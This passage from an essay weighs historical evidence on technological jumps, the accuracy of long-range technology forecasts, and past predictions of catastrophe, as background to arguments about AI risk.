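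Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, and the highest known temperature at which they do so jumped well above its trend in the 1980s. From 1911 the record rose slowly from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) towards 30, and physicists thought a successful 1957 theory ruled out anything much higher. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about 30 kelvin, and a related ceramic passed 90 the next year. At the old rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, a rise of 60 kelvin would have taken nearly 150 years. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year for a while, but that pace didn't last. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, a record of minus 220 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 133 kelvin, stood for more than thirty years.

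A trend can also jump when a steadily improving technology crosses a threshold on some other measure. The first Wright aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster every few years, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because no aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919 at an average of about four times the speed of the best liner, so sixteen years of improvement in aeroplane speed showed up in the record all at once.

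The threshold was even sharper for the intercontinental ballistic missile. These missiles burn their fuel early and then coast, so their range depends on their speed. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. An aircraft that set a record for the crossing in 1945 flew at 288 knots, and even in the late 1950s, 7,000 knots was hundreds of years ahead of the trend. Any missile that could make the trip was therefore bound to beat the record by a wide margin. Grace argues that someone who had watched rockets gain speed faster than aircraft could have predicted the jump.

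Other jumps came more from people who wanted something extreme and were willing to pay for it than from new engineering knowledge. The *Great Eastern*, designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell it existed because Brunel thought it would be good. Its owners never filled its holds, ran it at a loss for years, and sold it to a company that used it to lay the second telegraph cable. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air. It had poor accuracy and a small payload, but these were acceptable because its purpose was to frighten Parisians.

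A jump can also be followed by a long period without further progress. Nobody built anything taller than the largest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years, and by many measures no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* for forty years. Still, jumps often coincided with faster growth. In a quick count, Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

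### Famous advances without a large jump

Penicillin is a celebrated invention, but it produced no jump in the trends that AI Impacts checked. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time it was introduced, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Doctors already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet". As far as the researchers could tell, penicillin was not much more effective, though it was far less unpleasant to take. They had no good data on unpleasantness, so they may have missed penicillin's biggest improvement.

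Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out. The computer's victory over the world champion in 1997 fits this pattern, since a steadily rising rating will eventually pass the best human's without a jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the contest's earlier results. This is weaker evidence of smooth progress, because the contest had been running for just two years.

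Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the project, writes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that he would often look into a promising candidate for a jump and find that less famous inventions had already sped up progress, so that most or all of the supposed jump disappeared. The laser, for instance, came after powerful electrical lamps and the argon flash, a very bright light produced with explosives.

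### The odds for a single trend

On average, AI Impacts found 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year. If that rate holds, the chance that a given trend will have at least one such jump in the next fifty years is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percent.

This assumes that the rate is constant, that a jump in one year doesn't change the chance of a jump in another, and that the new trend resembles the 38 in the sample. All three assumptions are doubtful. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so 5 percent is too high for an ordinary trend. But most of the jumps they found happened after 1800, so it could be too low for a modern trend, unless the older jumps are missing only because the records are poor. The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates. Pooling the years of all the trends instead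 gives about 0.0002 a year, or a 1 percent chance in fifty years, but that figure is determined mostly by thousands of ancient years with poor records.

At the same rate, a jump is much more likely somewhere in a large group of trends than in any one of them. If 38 trends each run for fifty years, there are 1,900 chances for a jump, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰⁰, or about 85 percent, provided that the trends jump independently. Large jumps can therefore be rare in any particular trend and still happen somewhere in most people's lifetimes. A writer who looks back over all of technology will find striking examples, even if any given trend is very likely to stay smooth.

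On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in a trend. Someone who is sure that a measure will eventually reach a certain level should therefore start with a probability nearer to 14 percent than to 5 percent that such a jump will carry it past that level.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection effect by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere read briefly about 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the discontinuities seemed "big", or 24 percent of the 50 technologies. Sempere guessed that a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

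Sempere's yearly rate of big jumps depends heavily on the start date chosen for each technology. Among technologies that had a big jump, the average wait from first mention was 1,055 years, which gives a rate of about 0.001 a year. The wait is that long because people imagined technologies such as flying machines long before they could build them. If printing is left out and the count starts in 1750, or at the technology's start if that was later, the average wait is 88 years and the rate is roughly 0.01 a year. This higher rate would mean a 40 percent chance of a big jump within fifty years, but only for technologies that do jump at some point, and nobody can identify those beforehand.

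An AI Impacts researcher replied that Sempere's categories vary too much in breadth. Robotics, for example, includes far more technologies than condoms do, so most broad categories could contain a jump even if jumps were very rare. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24 percent of the broad categories and 24 percent of the narrow ones, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones. A bigger weakness of the count is that one person, with an admitted interest in discontinuities, made all fifty judgements.

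### How far ordinary trends stray

A forecast can also be badly wrong without any jump. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. They made forecasts from a series of past dates, using only the few years of data before each date, and compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts with the actual costs.

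In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount, μ, plus a random shock whose typical size is K. The shocks last, so an unusually good year lowers the starting point for every later year. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the slope, μ. This error affects the forecast more the further ahead the forecaster looks, but it shrinks with more years of data.

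Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, with μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and 33 years of past changes. For a forecast of the price in 2030, τ is 17. The expected change in the logarithm is −0.10 × 17 = −1.7, which means a price of about $0.15. The variance is

0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.0225 × 25.8 ≈ 0.58,

and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.76. On these figures there is only about a 1 percent chance that the price will not have fallen at all.

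But the simple formula understates the uncertainty. When Farmer and Lafond tested it, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they allow for this, the standard deviation for solar panels rises to about 1.03, and the chance that the price doesn't fall rises to about 5 percent. The price then has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 5 and 42 cents.

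Since the logarithm falls by 0.10 a year, an error of 1.03 amounts to ten years of progress. A forecaster looking seventeen years ahead can therefore be off by ten years when nothing unusual has happened. But gaining an extra ten years of progress in a single year would take a shock nearly seven times the typical size, and Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors are more common than their model implies.

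These results suggest much steadier progress than the list of ten jumps does, partly because the samples differ. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, and dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Cost records also begin only once a technology is on sale, so they cannot capture the arrival of the first aeroplane or the first atomic bomb. Their formula predicts well how fast an existing technology will improve, but is a poor guide to whether a new kind of technology will appear.

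Forecasting from cumulative production instead of time doesn't help much either. Many products get cheaper as industries gain experience making them, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on cumulative production with forecasts based on time alone. In the great majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

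### Does the choice of measure decide the answer?

Nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but may have been no advance in energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. These estimates don't suggest a leap in energy per dollar, but the evidence is thin, and the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of the bomb.

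Whether the transatlantic telegraph counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Grace's calculation uses a message of 140 characters. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so at that rate a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

One commenter on Sempere's post concluded that the idea of continuity is "almost completely useless" for thinking about risk. The commenter argued that with enough hindsight and digging in archives, somebody can always find a measure that rose smoothly, and that it would be better to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, as European ships were for the Aztecs. It is just as easy to invent a measure that jumps. AI Impacts excluded such measures, giving the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street, which jumped after her household found a cheap shop.

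AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on measures people care a lot about, because people search hard for improvements and find many small ones. Consistent with this, the 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The three trends closest to overall value for money had none, although they were also the hardest to measure.

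The objection is a good reason to choose a measure before looking at the data, and to choose one that matters for the decision. Some measures are still better than others. For a city within range of a single bomber, energy per unit of weight mattered much more than energy per dollar.

Measuring leaps in years can also hide a large one when the trend is fast. In the same discussion, a reader imagined a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing ten thousand times as much as the leading projects of the time. The computing power used for AI was growing so quickly that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count it as a leap.

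The readers also disagreed about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest model four months earlier. One reader saw no discontinuity, because GPT-3 predicted text about as well as earlier trends implied. Another agreed that GPT-3 probably wasn't a discontinuity, but pointed out that a model could be on trend at predicting text and still be far ahead of trend at reasoning or writing code.

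### Jumps and surprised experts

The Wright brothers' first flight, the best-known surprise in the argument about AI, is not among the ten jumps. AI Impacts starts its record of aircraft speed in 1903, so the first flight could not count as a jump. The only discontinuity in that record came in 1956. Grace adds that if the Wrights' machine could have crossed the Atlantic at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Sempere, who judged technologies as a whole, did count aviation as a big discontinuity.

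The intercontinental missile jumped about five centuries ahead of its trend, but an attentive observer could have seen it coming. Nuclear weapons also jumped ahead of their trend, and they surprised most people, though some physicists had taken the possibility seriously since early 1939. The 5 percent figure therefore describes how trends behave, not the chance that a confident expert is wrong. An expert may know of a threshold that the trend doesn't show, or may trust a theory that turns out to be mistaken, as the physicists who studied superconductors did.

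Korzekwa comes closer to the question of what experts know before an advance. From the cases that AI Impacts had studied, he drew four patterns:

- The first version of a technology is usually almost useless. Alcock and Brown crash-landed in Ireland, and the first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.
- Improvement then speeds up. The brightest artificial light had doubled in intensity about every ten years before 1945, but did so every six months for more than fifteen years after the invention of the laser.
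- Less famous advances usually come shortly before the famous one.
- Experts disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed.

The first pattern suggests that people often get some warning between a technology's arrival and its serious effects, but the second suggests the warning may be short. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception, because its builders needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material for experiments. Korzekwa thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. He drew them largely from candidates for discontinuities, so they may not hold for technologies that develop more gradually.

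The disagreement gives some support to the argument from past surprises, because it shows that experts can doubt a project that is close to success. Korzekwa adds that these experts mostly knew what they didn't know. Penicillin researchers disagreed about whether the drug was stable and how well it would treat patients, but agreed that the mould made a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. However, all of his examples are projects that succeeded. Experts have presumably disagreed just as much about projects that failed, and without a count of those, their disagreement is little evidence that a breakthrough is near.

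## Have technology forecasters been too timid or too bold?

Lists of famous wrong predictions suggest that experts are too timid. *Bad Tech Predictions*, a typical list, includes the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 forecast that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. It also includes the 2007 remark by Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, that the iPhone had "no chance" of winning a significant market share. Most such predictions underestimated a technology, although the list also includes Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be solved within two years.

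But people who compile these lists have a reason to prefer denials. Anyone with a smartphone can see why Ballmer's remark is funny, while few people remember who promised a technology that never came. The World Economic Forum's *5 times people predicted the future and got it really wrong* (2019) includes one such promise, from the Nobel-winning chemist Glenn Seaborg. He suggested that by 2020 people might breed apes for manual labour, and that trained apes might cause fewer accidents than human chauffeurs. To find out which error is more common, researchers have to grade whole collections of forecasts, including the dull ones.

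### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, contains the best-known collection of technology forecasts. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist turned forecaster who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experienced scientists and technologists independently grade the list of predicted innovations. A mark of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that had not come true yet, 4 a wrong one, and 5 "What were they thinking?" An innovation counted as right if its average mark was 2 or lower. This was a fairly strict test, since an innovation with seven marks of 2 and one 3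 would average 2.125 and fail. About 45 percent of the innovations passed.

The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and a wide range of uses for lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation (for days and for months), nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, computing and communication scored about 80 percent, and no other field scored above 50 percent.

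Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) tests this reading against a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities of about 17 to 83 percent. If the hundred innovations on the main list were more likely than that, each should have had a better than 83 percent chance.

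Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener gave most of the innovations a 65 to 90 percent chance. They would still have been overconfident, though less grossly. For comparison, when untrained people say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a hard general-knowledge question, they are right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

Others who graded the book's forecasts got similar results. The futurist Andy Hines judged that 49 percent of the same hundred innovations had clearly happened and another 25 percent were close. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 32 forecasts from the book, including some about population and the workforce, and counted 12 as successes.

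### Promises that failed

Experts famously underrated nuclear energy and flight, but later forecasts about both were much too bold. In 1960 Arthur C. Clarke imagined that, perhaps before the end of the century, huge factories would use cheap power from fusion (the joining of light atomic nuclei) to extract metals from seawater. Karnofsky lists this among Clarke's failures in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. No fusion reactor had supplied a power grid by 2025.

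In the late 1990s, the economist John Kay reread Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for *The future is not what it used to be*. They had foreseen fax machines, electronic banking and, as an outside possibility, pocket phones. But outside electronics, very few of the innovations they forecast had arrived. There were no undersea colonies, ocean mining, human hibernation, commuting by personal flying platform or artificial moons to light cities. They did best in electronics, but even there they were wrong about computers, mainly by being too cautious. They imagined terminals connected to a giant central machine and did not expect computers to become so small and cheap that people would own one.

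Kay's explanation is that they projected the pace of progress in their own time into the future. In 1939 travellers normally crossed the Atlantic by ship, and thirty years later they could fly across by jet in six hours. Anyone who expected similar improvement over the next thirty years would have been disappointed, because the flight in 1999 was much the same except for more comfortable seats.

Computing continued to improve at the same pace. Albright suggests that falling costs and rising capabilities were already visible in 1967 and made accurate forecasts possible. This is plausible, but it understates the difficulty, since nobody in 1967 could be sure that progress in computers would outlast progress in aircraft. Some of the computing forecasts were easy, though, such as "pervasive business use" of computers, which large companies were already buying in 1967.

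### Grading promises and denials together

Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they expected, so their list could hardly have shown that they were too timid. Most graded collections have the same limitation. Mullins reports that the 441 forecasts in the data set include no prediction that something would not happen by a certain date. Because graded collections consist mostly of predictions that something will happen, they will make forecasters look bold. Lists of blunders will make forecasters look timid, since most of the entries are predictions that something won't happen. Both effects will appear whatever error forecasters usually make.

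*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is more informative because it covers both predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same. Wise compared predictions that Americans made between 1890 and 1940 with what happened, and fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. The two kinds of prediction did not differ significantly in accuracy.

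If forecasters were usually too timid, predictions of no change should have done worse than predictions of change. Wise's result therefore counts against a literal reading of Clarke's First Law, which treats an eminent scientist's claim that a technology is impossible as a reason to expect it. The result fits Ord's view better, since predictions of no change failed often enough that nobody should rely heavily on one. However, the study could have missed a real difference if its sample was small, and predicting no change is not quite the same as calling an invention impossible.

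Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to forecasting accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was not related to it at all. This supports one premise of the argument from past surprises, that knowing a field well does not protect an expert from error. But the finding applies equally to experts who predict a technology and to those who rule it out.

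Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Someone in 1900 might have foreseen that millions of people would own cars without foreseeing what cars would do to city centres. Any claim that a future technology will be harmful or harmless is a prediction about effects, so it calls for extra caution.

### Whether and when

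*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. The study counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast period. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this test, 38 or 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of forecasts that looked further ahead did.

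That balance is less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers can measure an error in timing only if the event has happened. In Mullins's follow-up, which covered long-range forecasts on many subjects, the event had happened for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis. Those 236 again showed no general tendency to be early or late. But the comparison leaves out the forecasts that have never come true, which were the most clearly too bold.

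The same group of experts can be too cautious about some technologies and too hopeful about others. Mullins assessed 61 forecasts from expert opinion, nearly all from a 1964 RAND Corporation study, and only 10 succeeded. Of the 58 kept for the main analysis, 19 described events that had happened, on average about six years earlier than the experts had predicted. The experts were too hopeful about many of the events that had not happened.

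Part of the six-year gap probably comes from the method. A technology predicted for 2000 that arrives in 2040 is not yet in the data, so the average arrival looks earlier than it should. Some of the RAND forecasts also seem to describe things that already existed. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins dropped that forecast as an outlier, but similar ones may remain.

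The two studies disagree about what experts are good at. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In Mullins's data, only a third of the events that experts predicted had happened, compared with two thirds of those predicted by quantitative trends. Mullins's result depends almost entirely on one old study, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

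Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, networks and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

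The grading rules explain much of the gap between this result and the 14 percent. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if any country had a tested prototype by 2020, even if no army used it. They also gave partial credit and did not penalise a forecast if the technology arrived early. Some forecasts were fairly safe by the 1990s, such as the wide use of computers on the battlefield. Others contradicted each other. One forecaster expected no laser weapons on aircraft by 2020, while two expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft.

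Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count important technologies the forecasters failed to mention, which is a more serious gap. An army that prepared for everything the forecasters listed could still face a weapon that nobody had predicted.

### Why graders of the same person disagree

Grades for individual futurists vary even more. In 2022 Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published results he had commissioned from a consultancy, Arb Research. Its staff searched the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers for predictions reaching at least thirty years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases, they judged 44 percent of Isaac Asimov's predictions correct, 47 percent of Clarke's and 32 percent of Robert Heinlein's.

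Asimov's score depends heavily on how his predictions are graded. He made 23 correct predictions, 29 incorrect ones and 14 that were ambiguous or near misses. If those 14 count as wrong, his score is 35 percent. If only predictions about what technology would be able to do count, it is 73 percent. He scored zero in an earlier comparison of experts with psychics, published by the Center for Inquiry (1997).

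Bad luck is unlikely to explain the zero. Experts in that comparison made about seven predictions each, and someone with an independent 44 percent chance of being right on each prediction would miss all seven only about 2 percent of the time (0.56⁷ ≈ 0.017). The graders probably assessed different predictions or read them more strictly.

Graders can disagree even about the same predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models extract predictions from an Asimov article that Arb had already graded, and score them on the same three-point scale. Ten of the extracted predictions matched Arb's, and the models gave seven of those the same score as Arb had.

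Forecasts with dates are also hard to grade. H. G. Wells wrote in *Anticipations* (1901) that a successful aeroplane would very probably fly before 1950. The Wrights flew in 1903, so a grader could mark the forecast either right or decades too timid. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 percent of the book's predictions were "at least partly" right, which is a generous standard.

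Estimates of accuracy differ most for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting ever-faster technological progress. Kurzweil claims 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". The engineer and blogger Dan Luu checked a list of predictions that a supporter had cited as evidence for the claim, and found 7 percent correct. Karnofsky cites two other projects that graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, but wrong predictions for 2019 outnumbered right ones by almost three to one.

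Luu gave similarly low scores to other well-known futurists, including the physicist Michio Kaku (3 percent) and Patrick Dixon (10 percent), and found several too vague to score. Luu thinks many of them failed because they took a favourite trend and assumed it would continue or accelerate everywhere. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual rise in the United States at about 0.2 years per year.

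By contrast, Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100 percent. Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones. Caution can therefore earn a high score, but Luu picked Caplan from memory as someone with a good record, so Caplan's score does not show how cautious forecasters do in general.

Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Luu was looking for methods that reliably produce accurate forecasts, and by that standard most futurists failed. Karnofsky was defending thinking about the distant future, including the future of AI, and asked whether thoughtful people sometimes make correct predictions that were not obvious. Being right about half the time is respectable for that purpose. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were often overconfident, but denies that this made their forecasts worthless.

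### Why these records are hard to learn from

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from the record of forecasts made for ten or more years ahead, but concluded that it offers little of value. Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check against the actual figure of about 370.

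Researchers also differ in how they treat hedged forecasts. Mullins excluded statements that something "may" or "could" happen, while Kott and Perconti removed such qualifications and graded the rest as a plain prediction. Mullins would therefore have excluded Seaborg's remark that it "may be possible" to breed working apes, but Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a failure.

Most forecasters never stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Baselines that would show how hard the forecasts were, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple extension of the trend, are also rare. Without one, a forecaster can get a perfect score for an easy prediction, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Mullins did compare forecasts with random guesses, which would have succeeded 21 percent of the time under the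 study's assumptions, but Muehlhauser does not find the comparison convincing.

Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range studies included no plan to check the results and, as far as he could tell, nobody connected with them ever did. Forecasters who know that nobody will check their predictions may care more about being interesting than being accurate.

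These objections weaken the overall percentages most. Comparisons within a single study are more trustworthy because the same graders applied the same rules to both groups. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other fields, although easier questions could account for some of the difference.

### Which way the errors ran

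Forecasters can be both too bold and too timid, overrating the technologies they pick and overlooking others that succeed. Funk (2017) looked at the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* had selected. Only four of them had annual sales above $10 billion, compared with eight technologies that the magazine had not selected, three of which had sales above $100 billion. Sales are an imperfect measure of importance, but few other studies have counted the technologies that forecasters left out.

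| Kind of forecast | Direction of the errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and communication will improve and spread | Mostly right, but too timid about small, cheap computers | Albright; Kay |
| New technologies for energy, transport or medicine will arrive by a certain date | Too bold | Albright; Kay |
| Things will stay as they are | About as accurate as predictions of change | Wise |
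| When a technology will arrive, if it does | Too early about as often as too late | Fye and colleagues; Mullins |
| Which new technologies will sell most | Too bold about those chosen, too timid about those left out | Funk |
| How technology will affect society | Less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself; direction unclear | Wise |

A sceptic in 1967 who rejected every item on Kahn and Wiener's list would have been right slightly more often than they were, but would have wrongly dismissed satellite television and the spread of computers through business. Outside computing, it is therefore reasonable to doubt any prediction that a technology will arrive by a given date, but this doubt does not help identify the few predictions that will come true.

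The graded collections also undercount timid errors, because researchers can grade only what somebody thought to predict. Physicists who discussed atomic power in 1933 had not thought of uranium fission, so a grader who collected their forecasts would have found nothing about it to grade.

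## What does the record of predicted disasters show?

Critics of AI risk also appeal to history, arguing that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, writes in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017) that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate". In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) cites as examples predictions by the philosopher Bertrand Russell about nuclear war, the biologist Paul Ehrlich about famine, and two others about vanishing animal species and scarce oil. He concludes that readers should be skeptical of fears about AI.

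The strongest version of the argument is about how people come to believe in doom. Intelligent, well-informed people have repeatedly become convinced that some technology was about to destroy civilisation, and civilisation is still here. Their conviction was therefore a poor sign of danger, and today's warnings should be given less weight unless they rest on better evidence. This is compatible with the argument from past surprises, because experts could be unreliable both when they rule a technology out and when they say it will kill everyone.

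### How fears of apocalypse come and go

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor suggests how predictions of apocalypse spread and fade. In his account, intellectuals first identify something that would destroy civilisation if taken to its extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then use looser assumptions to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread this description without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

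Landau-Taylor dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that aircraft would do the most to destroy it. Bombers did destroy cities in the Second World War, but European civilisation survived. He estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets.

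In 1950 Szilard, who had been right about the chain reaction, described a hydrogen bomb wrapped in cobalt whose fallout could kill everyone on Earth. Landau-Taylor replies that the weather would spread the fallout too unevenly to kill everyone, and nobody ever built such a bomb. But Szilard was describing what the weapon could do, so his forecast did not fail just because nobody built one.

The account explains why people stop worrying about a danger better than it shows whether they should. A danger with a 1 percent chance of striking each year has about a 74 percent chance (0.99³⁰) of not striking in thirty years, so the public would usually have lost interest by then. But the danger would still be more likely than not to strike within the following century.

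Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs to be judged on its merits, and that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918. He objects that people leap from "possible in principle" to "soon" when they discuss AI. It is fair to ask for an argument for that step, whether or not earlier predictions of disaster were wrong.

### What the prophets predicted

In March 1963, in an interview published as Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963), Bertrand Russell said that the human race might well become extinct before the end of the century. He put the odds at "about three to one against survival", or a 75 percent chance of extinction. According to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 127997* (2015), he wrote to the magazine that month to say the interview was fine.

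The interviewer had just reminded him of a bolder warning, given at a London rally in October 1961, that it would take luck for even one person there to survive the next twelve months. Taken literally, that means a better than even chance of nuclear war within a year. A 75 percent chance of extinction by 2000 works out at under 4 percent a year (0.963³⁷ ≈ 0.25). The two forecasts are about different events, since a war could leave survivors. In the same interview, he estimated that a war would kill at least half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Britain and Western Europe. He called himself uninformed about the death toll and gave no calculation for the step from war to extinction, so "speaking as a mathematician" made the odds sound firmer than they were.

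Even so, surviving one century does not show that his odds were bad, because he had given survival one chance in four. The year he named in 1961 also included the Cuban missile crisis. His prediction for that year appears as a miss on a list of failed prophecies, but he thought the world had been extremely lucky.

Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* originally opened with a prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", as quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). A later printing has "the 1970s and 1980s" instead. Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost* recounts that he repeated the forecast on national television in February 1970, and Retro Report says he went on to predict that 65 million of the dead would be Americans.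 There were famines in those decades, but nothing on that scale. Ehrlich had also written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, but the rate fell.

The year-2000 computer bug was a real fault in many programs, which stored the year as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a computer consultant, brought it to wide attention in 1993 with his article "Doomsday 2000". Predictions ranged from wrong bills to the collapse of civilisation. The economist Edward Yardeni was one of the few people to give a number, putting the chance of a worldwide recession at 70 percent. There were scattered minor failures on 1 January 2000, and no worldwide recession that year.

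The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) adds Yudkowsky to the list for claiming that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Nanotechnology here means machines that build things atom by atom. The fear was that armies would use them as weapons, or that they would copy themselves until they consumed the Earth, an outcome known as grey goo.

The Guardian's version is slightly wrong. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes the original passage, where 2010 is Yudkowsky's guess at when nanotechnology would arrive. But Yudkowsky did expect disaster to follow, and he gave odds:

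- In a mailing-list post of January 1999, *Major Technologies*, he named grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology as the most probable ways for humanity to die. He thought everything would be over, one way or the other, by about 2025 and by 2040 at the latest.
- In another 1999 message, which *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reprints, he gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving and expected a war with nanotechnology before 2015.
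- Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, put a 95 percent chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, and wrote that if nobody intervened, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. His proposed remedy was to build a superhuman AI first.

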